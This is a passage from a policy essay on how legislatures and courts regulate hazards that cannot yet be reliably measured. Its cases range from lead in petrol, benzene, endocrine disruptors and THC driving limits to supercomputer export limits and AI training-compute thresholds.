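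Wright also relied on the word "endanger", which does not require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had referred to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which did require actual harm. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that harm must at least be probable. The court refused to set a fixed probability because danger depends on both the likelihood of harm and its severity. A small chance of disaster can count as a danger even if the same chance of a minor harm would not. The agency did not need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

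A forward-looking trigger gives much better notice when it controls a regulator's power to make rules than when it directly determines whether someone has committed an offence. The "will endanger" test applied to the agency, while the refiners had to obey a limit in grams per gallon, which they could measure. A trigger that varies with the severity of the harm seems more open to the vagueness challenges that succeeded in *Johnson*, the case about the "ordinary" burglary, when it defines the offence itself.

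The decision had less legal support than it appeared to. Wright cited *Reserve Mining* as directly applicable precedent, but the judges in that case had borrowed much of their reasoning from his dissent to the panel's ruling on lead. Congress removed most of the doubt in 1977 by changing the test in the Clean Air Act to whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Later evidence also supported the agency. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, roughly in line with the decline in the use of lead in petrol.

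### The limit set in the Benzene case

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far a regulator could rely on uncertainty. The case concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia in workers exposed to high concentrations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had cut the permitted level in the air from 10 parts per million to 1.

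OSHA had very little evidence about exposure at 10 parts per million or below. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with 0.2 expected at the normal rate. But the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and the study found no leukaemia deaths among people exposed to much more benzene. OSHA relied mainly on a general policy of presuming that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then setting the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

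The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for only part of the majority, said that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people do not call driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. Congress had put the burden of proof on industry in some other laws on toxic substances but not in this one, and OSHA could not shift that burden itself.

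OSHA had to be more than 50 per cent sure that a significant risk existed, but the risk itself could be much smaller than 50 per cent. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. If the flagged items in the invented example were deadly, a regulator with that test could easily show that they posed a significant risk. OSHA, however, had no agreed estimate of the risk. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, but the agency rejected his method.

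In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, OSHA argued that it would now have to wait for workers to die. Justice Stevens answered that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also set a looser limit and require medical tests for workers exposed below that limit, which would reveal whether the limit was too high. Justice Marshall, joined by three colleagues, dissented and accused Stevens of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. Marshall had a point, because the statute told the regulator to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" would suffer serious damage to health.

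The requirement has prevented some regulations and only delayed others. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Labor Department did not find enough evidence of a significant risk in 1985 to justify lower limits on cotton dust in cottonseed mills. Medical experts had agreed that the dust was biologically active and unanimously recommended health checks for the workers. For benzene, OSHA estimated how many deaths a limit of 1 part per million would prevent and adopted that limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

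### Europe's ban on antibiotics in animal feed

European courts have accepted less evidence. In 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, according to the Court of First Instance's *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health*, a 1999 press release about Pfizer's failed attempt to suspend the ban. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to antibiotics and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proved this when the Council acted, as the court acknowledged in a later press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The EU's scientific advisers had concluded that virginiamycin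 posed no immediate risk.

The court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). *Precautionary Principle*, a journal article on the case, quotes the judgment's two main limits. The institutions did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They had to assess how likely and how serious the harm was before they acted. They could reject their advisers' conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

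A regulator in OSHA's position might have done better under this approach, because the European court did not require regulators to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It would still have needed to assess benzene itself, and a general presumption about every chemical that causes cancer might not have been enough. The European approach lets authorities act earlier, but makes it harder for companies to predict when they will.

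### Ordering the missing test

If a test could be done but has not been, the law can require it. The U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA make manufacturers test a chemical if it "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment and there is too little information to judge. Congress set a higher threshold for the more burdensome step of banning or restricting the chemical, for which the agency had to find that it "presents or will present" such a risk.

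In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit considered how low that trigger was for 2-ethylhexanoic acid, which companies use to make other chemicals. Manufacturers argued that the agency could order tests only if an unreasonable risk was more probable than not. The court disagreed and required only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting one. The agency could infer from how companies made and used the acid that workers came into contact with it, without documenting actual cases. The manufacturers' reading would have defeated the provision's purpose, because an agency that already knows a risk is probable has much less need for the test.

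This directly answers the third premise of the measurability objection, since a law can help create the evidence that critics say is missing. In the invented example, regulators might order a test of an item before they have any results for it, because 5 per cent of such items are dangerous. The American provision worked less well because the EPA needed some information about a chemical before it could demand more, and it had to write a regulation each time. By 2005 it had required tests of fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market in 1979. In 2016 Congress let the agency order tests without a full regulation and, for some purposes, without first finding that a chemical may be risky.

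An order to test also assumes that someone knows how to run the test. Toxicologists have standard methods for dosing rats with a chemical and counting tumours. If nobody has a method for measuring a property, a company can obey the order in good faith and still produce inconclusive data.

### Experiments that might create a more dangerous pathogen

Sometimes the test itself is dangerous. Nobody can measure how easily an altered virus spreads until someone has made it, and by then it could escape from the laboratory. A rule that required proof first would therefore take effect too late to prevent that risk.

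The U.S. government's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research required federally funded scientists to seek extra review before starting certain experiments if these were "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more dangerous in specified ways, for example by making it spread more easily or evade immunity. A result met this standard if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not have to be confident that it would happen, but a technically possible result did not count if it was highly unlikely.

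This wording gives reviewers a question they can answer before the experiment, although two experts may disagree about what is trivial. It also does not cover results that reviewers fail to foresee. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that, while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, they had added a gene to mousepox and produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. Under a test of reasonable anticipation, reviewers who did not foresee that result would have had no reason to stop the work.

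The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order defined the research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of several outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Scientists can check in advance whether they seek such an outcome, but they cannot know whether an experiment will achieve it, so anyone deciding whether to fund the work still has to predict the result.

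### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act also shows how a legislature can decide who bears the uncertainty without changing the formal burden of proof. Under the 1976 version, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. It had to submit any safety data it had, but it did not have to run a basic set of tests. If the agency did nothing before the review period ended, the company could begin production. Missing data therefore favoured the manufacturer, which had little reason to run a test that might reveal a hazard.

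Before the 2016 amendment, a company could go ahead if the EPA did not respond in time. Now it must wait for the agency to decide. It can go ahead if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If there is too little information to judge, the agency must issue an order that limits or prohibits production as far as needed to protect against such a risk. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still cannot start until the agency decides.

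Congress left the EPA formally responsible for determining whether a chemical is safe, rather than requiring manufacturers to prove it. But a company that supplies no data now risks delay or restrictions, which gives it a reason to run tests. The drawback is that harmless chemicals also have to wait, and the agency has missed the 90-day deadline in most cases.

A presumption is a more limited way to shift the burden of proof, because the other side must first prove a simpler fact. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than a set amount of compute, though the developer can argue otherwise.

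### New Zealand's market for low-risk drugs

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 put the whole burden of proof on sellers. Like Britain three years later, New Zealand was trying to control new synthetic drugs, but it also gave manufacturers a way to sell them legally. They could get a product approved by showing that it posed "no more than a low risk of harm" to users. Parliament passed the Act by 119 votes to 1.

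The government allowed dozens of existing products to stay on sale under interim approvals while it set up the full system. After public complaints about the shops and their customers, Parliament cancelled all the interim approvals in May 2014. In response to protests against animal testing, it also barred the expert committee that assessed products from using animal tests as evidence of safety. The committee could still consider an overseas animal test that showed a product was too risky.

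This rule made approval extremely difficult. Ethics reviewers normally expect animal results before researchers give an unfamiliar compound to people, and laboratory methods could not yet replace all animal tests. To prove low risk in humans, a company would almost certainly need human trials, but it could hardly begin them responsibly without the kind of animal evidence that the committee had to ignore. Ten years after the Act passed, the regulator had approved no products.

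New Zealand's experience suggests that whether a burden of proof can be met depends on which evidence the law lets people use. It does not show that a drug's low risk is impossible to measure, because Parliament excluded animal tests on ethical grounds and did not claim that these imperfect tests were useless. Medicines regulation puts a similar burden on manufacturers, with very different results. American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe since 1938 and effective since 1962, and the Food and Drug Administration still approves dozens every year. The agency tells companies what kinds of trials it expects, and it weighs a medicine's risks against its benefits, whereas New Zealand's test of low risk did not weigh benefits.

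### When a burden of proof becomes a ban

Critics of reversing the burden of proof argue that a requirement nobody can meet is a hidden ban. A legislature can claim to be regulating a product while ensuring that no one can sell it, and so avoid defending a prohibition. New Zealand after 2014 fits this description quite well. The danger is greatest if the law demands proof that a product poses no risk at all. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's summary of European rulings on pesticides, notes that such proof is practically impossible and that the authorities cannot make it a condition for relaxing a preventive measure.

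Defenders reply that someone has to bear the uncertainty. If a seller does not have to show that a new drug is safe, customers bear the risk that it isn't. The seller usually knows more about the product, can pay for tests and will keep the profits, so it seems fair to make the seller investigate. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on sellers, but it does not justify a burden that no available evidence could meet.

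One way to tell whether a requirement to prove safety is effectively a ban is to ask the legislature or regulator to describe, in advance, results that would be enough for approval. An official at a medicines agency can do this. If nobody can, because no test exists or because the law excludes every useful one, the legislature should openly call the measure a ban and defend it as one. A ban may be justified if the possible harm is grave and the product is easy to do without. The legislature could also impose a moratorium that ends on a fixed date unless renewed, so that legislators have to reconsider whether a test has become available.

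A burden of proof that regulators cannot meet creates the opposite problem, because it in effect permits the activity. If the 1975 panel's ruling on petrol had stood, refiners could have kept adding lead for as long as scientists could not separate its effects from those of lead in food.

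## Statutes that leave the test to be written later

Some legislatures have regulated products because of an effect that no reliable test could yet detect, and left an agency to decide later how to detect it. They expected a test soon after the law passed. The European Union and the United States both did this for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that cause harm by disturbing hormones, and in both places the test arrived years late.

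### Europe's ban on hormone-disrupting biocides

Biocides include disinfectants, insect sprays and wood preservatives. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2012), authorities may not normally approve an active substance for these products if it has endocrine-disrupting properties that may harm people. They can make an exception if, for example, the risk is negligible even in realistic worst-case use, or if a refusal would do society disproportionate harm. The regulation did not explain how to recognise an endocrine disruptor, but required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt scientific criteria by 13 December 2013.

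Until the criteria were in place, authorities had to use a proxy built from existing hazard classes. They had to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it was suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction. They could also do so if it was suspected of harming reproduction and was toxic to the organs that make hormones. The proxy would miss a substance that disturbed the thyroid but was not suspected of harming reproduction, and would wrongly include one that caused tumours and infertility without acting on hormones.

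The Commission published draft criteria but did not adopt them. In the summer of 2013 critics said that the drafts had no scientific basis and would disrupt the EU's internal market. Sweden complained in October. The Commission answered in February 2014 that it would first assess the impact of the possible criteria and consult the public, and in May it was still doing so. Sweden sued in July. *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers, records that four other member states, the European Parliament and the Council took Sweden's side.

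The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden in December 2015, a month after the hearing. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt criteria by the deadline, and scientific criticism of its drafts did not affect that duty. It found that no provision required an impact assessment, and that even a compulsory one would not have excused the delay. The legislature had already balanced trade against health, and the Commission could not reopen the question.

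The court declared that the Commission had broken the law, but it did not impose a fine or write the criteria itself. The Commission took another twenty months to adopt them. *Disrupted Criteria* (2017), a report by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, counted four drafts between June 2016 and February 2017. The Commission adopted the final version in September 2017, and it applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline.

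Missing science explains only part of this delay. The criteria in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100* (2017) rely on a definition of endocrine disruptors that a World Health Organization programme proposed in 2002. The EU's food safety agency endorsed that definition in February 2013, ten months before the deadline.

Much of the remaining dispute was about how strong the evidence had to be. PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides, complains in *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)* that industry lobbying confined the criteria to known and presumed disruptors and left out suspected ones. Whoever was responsible, laboratory tests could not settle how many harmless products to ban in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. Roger (2016), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, reads the judgment as a reminder that strong private opposition does not entitle the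 Commission to alter the level of protection the legislature chose. She thought the 2016 drafts showed that the Commission had not accepted this.

### What the criteria require

Under the criteria, a substance is an endocrine disruptor for humans if it alters how the hormone system works and thereby harms an intact organism or its offspring. Assessors weigh all the relevant studies, including negative ones, and judge the causal link by its "biological plausibility". A compound that acts on a hormone receptor in a dish but never harms an animal does not qualify, so the criteria avoid one weakness of Britain's receptor tests for drugs. Harm in animals is presumed relevant to humans, but a manufacturer can rebut that presumption with other evidence.

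These criteria are closer to a method of reasoning than to a reliable test in the strict sense. They include no error rate, and two panels of experts could weigh the same studies differently.

When the criteria began to apply, many manufacturers had never done the necessary studies. PAN Europe reports that authorities paused pesticide assessments to ask for more data. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists the new criteria as one of five main reasons for delays in the EU's review of older biocides. That review began in 2000 and was due to finish in 2010, but the deadline is now the end of 2030. The studies are expensive, often because they require tests on vertebrates. If the law had required companies to start the most obviously relevant studies in 2012, authorities would have had some of the data when the criteria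 took effect.

The results so far are modest. The EU's 2009 pesticide law contains a similar ban and also relied on interim criteria at first. From 2014 onwards, EFSA, the food safety agency, published conclusions covering the possible hormonal effects of 41 pesticide ingredients and identified concerns about 15. According to PAN Europe, the interim criteria never led to a ban. The first bans under the final criteria came in November 2023, fourteen years after the law. PAN Europe's table lists ten ingredients that the EU has refused or withdrawn, with the last ban due to take effect in December 2026. Hormonal effects were not always the only reason; the EU's decision on the weedkiller triflusulfuron-methyl, published on EUR-Lex, also cites groundwater contamination.

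SDU's *New website provides overview of endocrine disruptors in the EU*, an announcement by a Danish university, describes lists covering all kinds of chemicals that five national governments launched in 2020. The lists contained 19 substances that the EU had identified as endocrine disruptors and 84 under investigation. Authorities identified many of the 19 under the EU's general chemicals law, which lets them identify dangerous substances case by case. They had identified an endocrine disruptor that way in 2011, before the biocides regulation existed. Experts could therefore recognise clear cases without general criteria, but the lack of criteria made it harder to decide consistently about hundreds of pesticides and biocides.

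### America's "validated" tests

The U.S. Congress gave a similar task to the EPA in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The agency had two years to develop a programme for screening pesticides, three to start it and four to report on its progress. It had to find out whether pesticides could affect people in a similar way to natural oestrogen, and it could add other hormonal effects to the screening. The Act left the agency to use its other powers to act on the chemicals that the screening identified, rather than banning them automatically.

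Congress required the agency to use "appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information". Scientists validate a test by checking that different laboratories get consistent results with it and that those results are relevant to the effect of concern. The Act therefore came close to writing the second premise of the measurability objection into law, because the agency had to establish that its tests were reliable before using them.

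The EPA planned to test chemicals in two stages. Eleven shorter tests would show whether a chemical interacted with the hormone system, and longer animal studies would then show what harm it did and at what dose. Environmental groups sued over the delays in 1999 and reached a settlement in 2001. The agency still did not order companies to run the first tests until October 2009, ten years after the deadline for starting the programme. In 2011 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that the EPA had not yet determined whether any chemical was a potential endocrine disruptor.

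The first results came in 2015 and covered 52 chemicals. Twenty showed no sign of interacting with the hormone system. Another 14 did interact, but the EPA already had enough information to conclude that they posed no risk. It recommended further tests for the other 18. In 2021 the inspector general reported that the agency had made limited progress and had still not tested all pesticides for these effects, although the Act required it to. Some staff said that managers had told them to behave as if the programme had lost its budget.

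Farmworker and environmental groups sued again in December 2022. Under a new strategy announced in October 2023, the EPA would make more use of the studies that companies already submit when they register a pesticide, and would first seek missing data on 30 high-priority pesticides. It could have relied on existing studies much earlier, since the 1996 Act allowed "other scientifically relevant information" as well as validated tests. The demand for validation slowed the programme in its first decade. The agency had a working set of tests by 2015, but little happened after that, mainly because of money and priorities.

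### A definition more precise than the instruments

The EU's definition of a nanomaterial failed in a different way. In October 2011 the Commission recommended that EU laws treat a material as a nanomaterial if at least 50 per cent of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in one or more external dimensions. Particles stuck together in clumps count individually. The definition clearly specifies the size range, the percentage and what to count, but counting the particles was difficult.

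A hypothetical powder is made of two sizes of sphere. Large spheres 1,000 nanometres across make up 99 per cent of its weight, and small spheres 50 nanometres across make up the rest. One large sphere weighs as much as 8,000 small ones, so nearly 99 per cent of the particles are small and the powder is a nanomaterial. A laboratory that overlooks the small spheres will conclude that the powder is not a nanomaterial.

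One common way to measure particles is to shine a laser through a liquid containing them and estimate their size from the scattered light. But a 100-nanometre particle scatters roughly a million times as much light as a 10-nanometre one, so a few larger particles can hide many smaller ones. An electron microscope shows single particles, but in a clump it can be hard to see where one ends and the next begins. The Commission acknowledged in 2011 that different methods might not give comparable results, and in 2012 its research centre concluded that no available method worked for every material. A material near the 50 per cent threshold could therefore fall on either side of it, depending on which laboratory a company hired.

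The Commission planned to review the definition by December 2014 but did not revise it until June 2022. It kept the size range and the percentage, limited the definition to solid particles and clarified which particles in a clump to count. It also added a shortcut based on surface area, which laboratories can often measure more easily than they can count particles. Small particles have much more surface for their volume than large ones, so a company can treat a material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre as outside the definition without counting particles. A higher reading does not prove that a material meets the definition, so the company must still examine the particles.

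The recommendation is not binding, but the legislature put a version of the 2011 definition into the biocides regulation. The regulation thus specified one property in detail before laboratories could measure it reliably and left another for the Commission to define. According to *COM(2024)214* (2024), the European Commission's report on its powers under the regulation, the Commission may adapt the nanomaterial definition to technical and scientific progress.

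### How better science widened the Delaney Clause

A test that improves after a law passes can also cause trouble, as happened with the Delaney Clause in the United States. The clause, which Congress enacted in 1958, prohibits regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer. Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960. Neither clause sets a minimum level of risk.

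Over the next three decades, toxicologists gave large doses of many more chemicals to rodents and found more that caused cancer. Chemists, who had once struggled to detect parts per million in food, learned to detect parts per billion. The clause's wording stayed the same, but regulators had to apply it to more products and smaller risks. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused tumours in rats, Congress quickly suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

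In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit considered two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The FDA estimated that a user's lifetime risk of cancer was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. At the orange dye's estimated risk, if every American of the time had used it for life, there would have been about a 1 per cent chance that it caused even one cancer. The agency had approved both dyes, reasoning that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

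The court accepted that the risks were trivial, noting that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days would carry a greater risk, one in a million. But it found the clause's wording rigid and concluded that Congress had intended this, so the FDA could not make an exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same conclusion about four pesticides. The EPA had allowed their residues in processed food because it thought the cancer risk negligible, and the court held that only Congress could change the rule.

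In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which also ordered the endocrine screening, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them.

The Delaney Clause still governs other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and oral medicines because it had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the dye did so through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. Under the EU's criteria for endocrine disruptors, a manufacturer could have used that evidence to rebut the presumption that results from animals apply to people, but the Delaney Clause does not allow such a rebuttal.

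The clause has a reasonable defence. Scientists extrapolated the estimate of one in 19 billion from animals given far larger doses, and different assumptions could have produced a very different number. A legislature that distrusts such estimates may prefer a rule that avoids them, particularly for dyes, which do little except improve a product's appearance. This defence is weaker for a pesticide that protects a food crop, and weaker still if the agency believes the mechanism does not exist in people.

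### What to settle when the law passes

These cases suggest that a legislature that leaves a test to be written later should decide some matters at the start, most urgently which rule will apply in the meantime. An interim rule prevents a gap, but it can also remove the pressure to finish the test. The EU's interim criteria led to no pesticide bans, so manufacturers had little reason to want them replaced. AI policies and proposals have included interim rules too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a training-compute figure as an interim definition until the Commerce Department wrote its own. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have kept its original compute threshold in force until the state agency adopted a new one.

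A deadline does little unless someone loses when the agency misses it. Sweden obtained only a declaration, two years after the deadline had passed, and the EPA's missed deadlines led to decades of litigation. Congress set a stronger deadline in its 1984 amendments to hazardous waste law, which required the EPA to write treatment standards for several groups of waste, the last by May 1990. If the EPA failed, companies could no longer bury the untreated waste in landfills. Industry therefore needed the standards as much as environmentalists did, and the agency met the final deadline.

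An automatic ban works best when the agency needs only effort and money to write the missing rule. In 1984, for example, engineers already knew how to treat most hazardous waste. If scientists can't find a way to detect an effect, the ban becomes permanent. A legislature could instead impose a milder consequence, such as requiring companies to report their products or limit sales until the test is ready.

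The agency also needs the power to revise the test. The FDA and the EPA could not exempt negligible risks from the Delaney Clause, so the pesticide problem lasted until Congress acted, 38 years after passing the clause. The European Commission can amend its criteria for endocrine disruptors without new legislation. By June 2025, it had to give national experts an assessment of how the criteria were working, and it announced its *Assessment of the experience gained from the application of the scientific criteria* (2025) that November.

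But officials who can revise a test can also change how much protection the law provides. In October 2017 the European Parliament vetoed the Commission's draft criteria for pesticides because they exempted some chemicals designed to attack the hormones of pests, and the Commission had to drop the exemption. The biocide criteria still contain such an exemption. If a product is meant to kill insects through their hormones, for example, assessors ignore the effects of that intended action on other animals in the same phylum, such as spiders and crabs.

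### Who may define the term after *Loper Bright*

In the United States, a legislature that wants an agency to write or revise a definition must now say so more explicitly. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Department of Energy won the 2011 dispute over "small" electric motors under that doctrine. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended it and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

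*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses the motors case to show why it matters whether a statute expressly authorises an agency to define a term. The statute told the Department to prescribe tests and efficiency standards for small electric motors, but did not expressly authorise it to define them. Today a court that found no implied authority would compare the Department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the better reading. If Congress had explicitly directed the Department to define the term, *Loper Bright* would not prevent it from doing so.

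The ruling affects disputes about what a statute means more than disputes about evidence. The Court said judges should still review an agency's factual findings deferentially. If the EPA found that a pesticide blocks oestrogen, a court would ask whether the evidence reasonably supported the finding. But if a statute restricted "endocrine disruptors" without defining them, the court would decide for itself whether the term included chemicals that scientists only suspect of disrupting hormones. The ruling would not have changed the result in the Delaney cases, which the agencies lost even under *Chevron*.

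Congress also has to decide how much freedom to give the agency. If an AI law lets the agency update only the training-compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to a better measure when one appears. A very broad power carries legal risks. The Constitution requires Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency's rules. Courts have applied this requirement leniently. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in 2025. But since 2022 the Court has also expressly required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. A definition that determined which AI models a company could release might well involve such a question.

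A statute could meet these concerns by naming the term to be defined and the agency that will define it, stating the harm the definition should address, and explicitly letting the agency change the kind of test as well as the numerical threshold. Even then, the agency would normally have to publish a proposed change and answer public comments, which can take from several months to several years. Congress can shorten that procedure, but the agency would then hear less criticism of a test before it took effect.

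## Measurable proxies, from drug-driving limits to training compute

A legislature that cannot wait for an agency to write a test can regulate something people can already measure. This is the most common approach when no test exists, and Congress used it for beer in 1919.

Blood-alcohol limits for drivers show what a good proxy needs. It should track the property the law is meant to regulate. Blood alcohol does this fairly well because alcohol spreads through the water in the body, so its level in the blood is a reasonable guide to its level in the brain. Officials should be able to measure the proxy in time to act, and a breath test takes minutes. The proxy should also be hard to manipulate, and a driver can lower blood alcohol only by drinking less or waiting. Finally, it should be possible to update the limit, as American states have done by moving from initial figures of around 0.15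 per cent to 0.08 or lower.

### Cannabis in the blood

Several states tried to repeat this success with THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. In Washington State, a driver commits an offence by having at least 5 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood within two hours of driving, even if nobody saw bad driving. Colorado uses the same figure, but only to permit the jury to infer that the driver was impaired. England and Wales set their limit at 2 nanograms in 2015.

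In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Congress in *Marijuana-Impaired Driving* that THC levels are a poor guide to impairment. THC dissolves in fat, so it leaves the blood quickly. Its level there peaks around the time a person finishes smoking and falls by 80 to 90 per cent over the next hour and a half, while driving ability is still getting worse. Daily users can still have measurable THC in their blood days after they last smoked. A blood sample taken two hours after a traffic stop can therefore miss an impaired driver who uses cannabis occasionally, or wrongly implicate a sober driver who uses it every day.

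NHTSA had also compared about 3,000 drivers who crashed in Virginia Beach with about 6,000 who had not. Drivers with THC in their bodies were 25 per cent more likely to have crashed, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, sex and other factors. Drivers with an alcohol level of 0.08 per cent were about four times as likely to crash as sober ones. The researchers could record only whether THC was present, so they counted impaired drivers together with people who had smoked days earlier. The figures therefore do not show that driving after smoking cannabis is safe.

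### How courts treated the limits and the roadside tests

The Washington Supreme Court upheld that state's 5-nanogram THC limit in *State v. Fraser* (2022). It accepted that the limit does not identify impairment in every driver, but found it reasonably related to recent cannabis use, which is related to impairment. It also rejected a vagueness claim, because although drivers cannot work out when their blood will fall below the limit, they know that the offense depends on their THC level and can avoid the risk by not driving after they smoke.

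Prosecutors in Arizona relied on a weaker proxy. The state prohibits driving with an illegal drug "or its metabolite" in the body, and they charged a man whose blood contained only carboxy-THC, a by-product that does not impair people and can remain in the body for weeks. In 2014 the Arizona Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover carboxy-THC. A year later it allowed registered medical-cannabis patients to defend themselves by proving that they had too little THC in their blood to be impaired. This is hard to prove because scientists have not agreed on a level that impairs people.

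Massachusetts has no THC limit, so its prosecutors have to prove that the drug impaired the person's driving. In *Commonwealth v. Gerhardt* (2017), police stopped Thomas Gerhardt for driving at night without rear lights, and he admitted smoking marijuana. He did badly when officers asked him to walk heel to toe and stand on one leg. Researchers had validated these exercises as signs of drunkenness, but studies of cannabis users had produced conflicting results. The state's highest court ruled that officers could describe what they saw, because poor balance and trouble following instructions are relevant to driving. They could not say that a driver had "failed" a test, or give an opinion that he was high.

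A later experiment supports the court's caution. In *Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence of Cannabis*, Marcotte and colleagues gave volunteers either cannabis or a placebo to smoke and had trained officers examine them about 70 minutes later. The officers classified 98 of the 121 cannabis smokers as impaired, but also 31 of the 63 people who smoked the placebo. That is a false-positive rate of 49 per cent, so poor performance on these tests is weak evidence by itself.

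### Supercomputers that became desktops

THC was a poor proxy from the start, but other proxies work at first and fail as technology changes. The United States, for example, restricted exports of supercomputers that other countries might use to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the limit was 195 in 1991. The government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, to 85,000. The limit roughly doubled every year because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop by surrounding it with tanks and boasting that the government had classified it as a weapon.

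Raising the limit also did not stop buyers from linking many ordinary computers, each far below the limit, into a cluster, which by the late 1990s could outperform most supercomputers. Officials could still measure a single machine's speed accurately, but that speed no longer indicated much about what the buyer could do. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

A manufacturer can also design a product around a published number, as Theresa May feared drug makers would. When the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the new chips a year later, waiving its usual 30-day waiting period.

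### Estimating training compute

AI laws also count operations, but they measure the total used to train a model rather than the speed of a machine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns by predicting text one fragment, or token, at a time. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

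6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Suppose it runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. That is accurate enough for most models, since their totals vary by factors of ten or more, but it leaves some doubt about whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

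### The figures in law

| Law | Training compute above | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the classification | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
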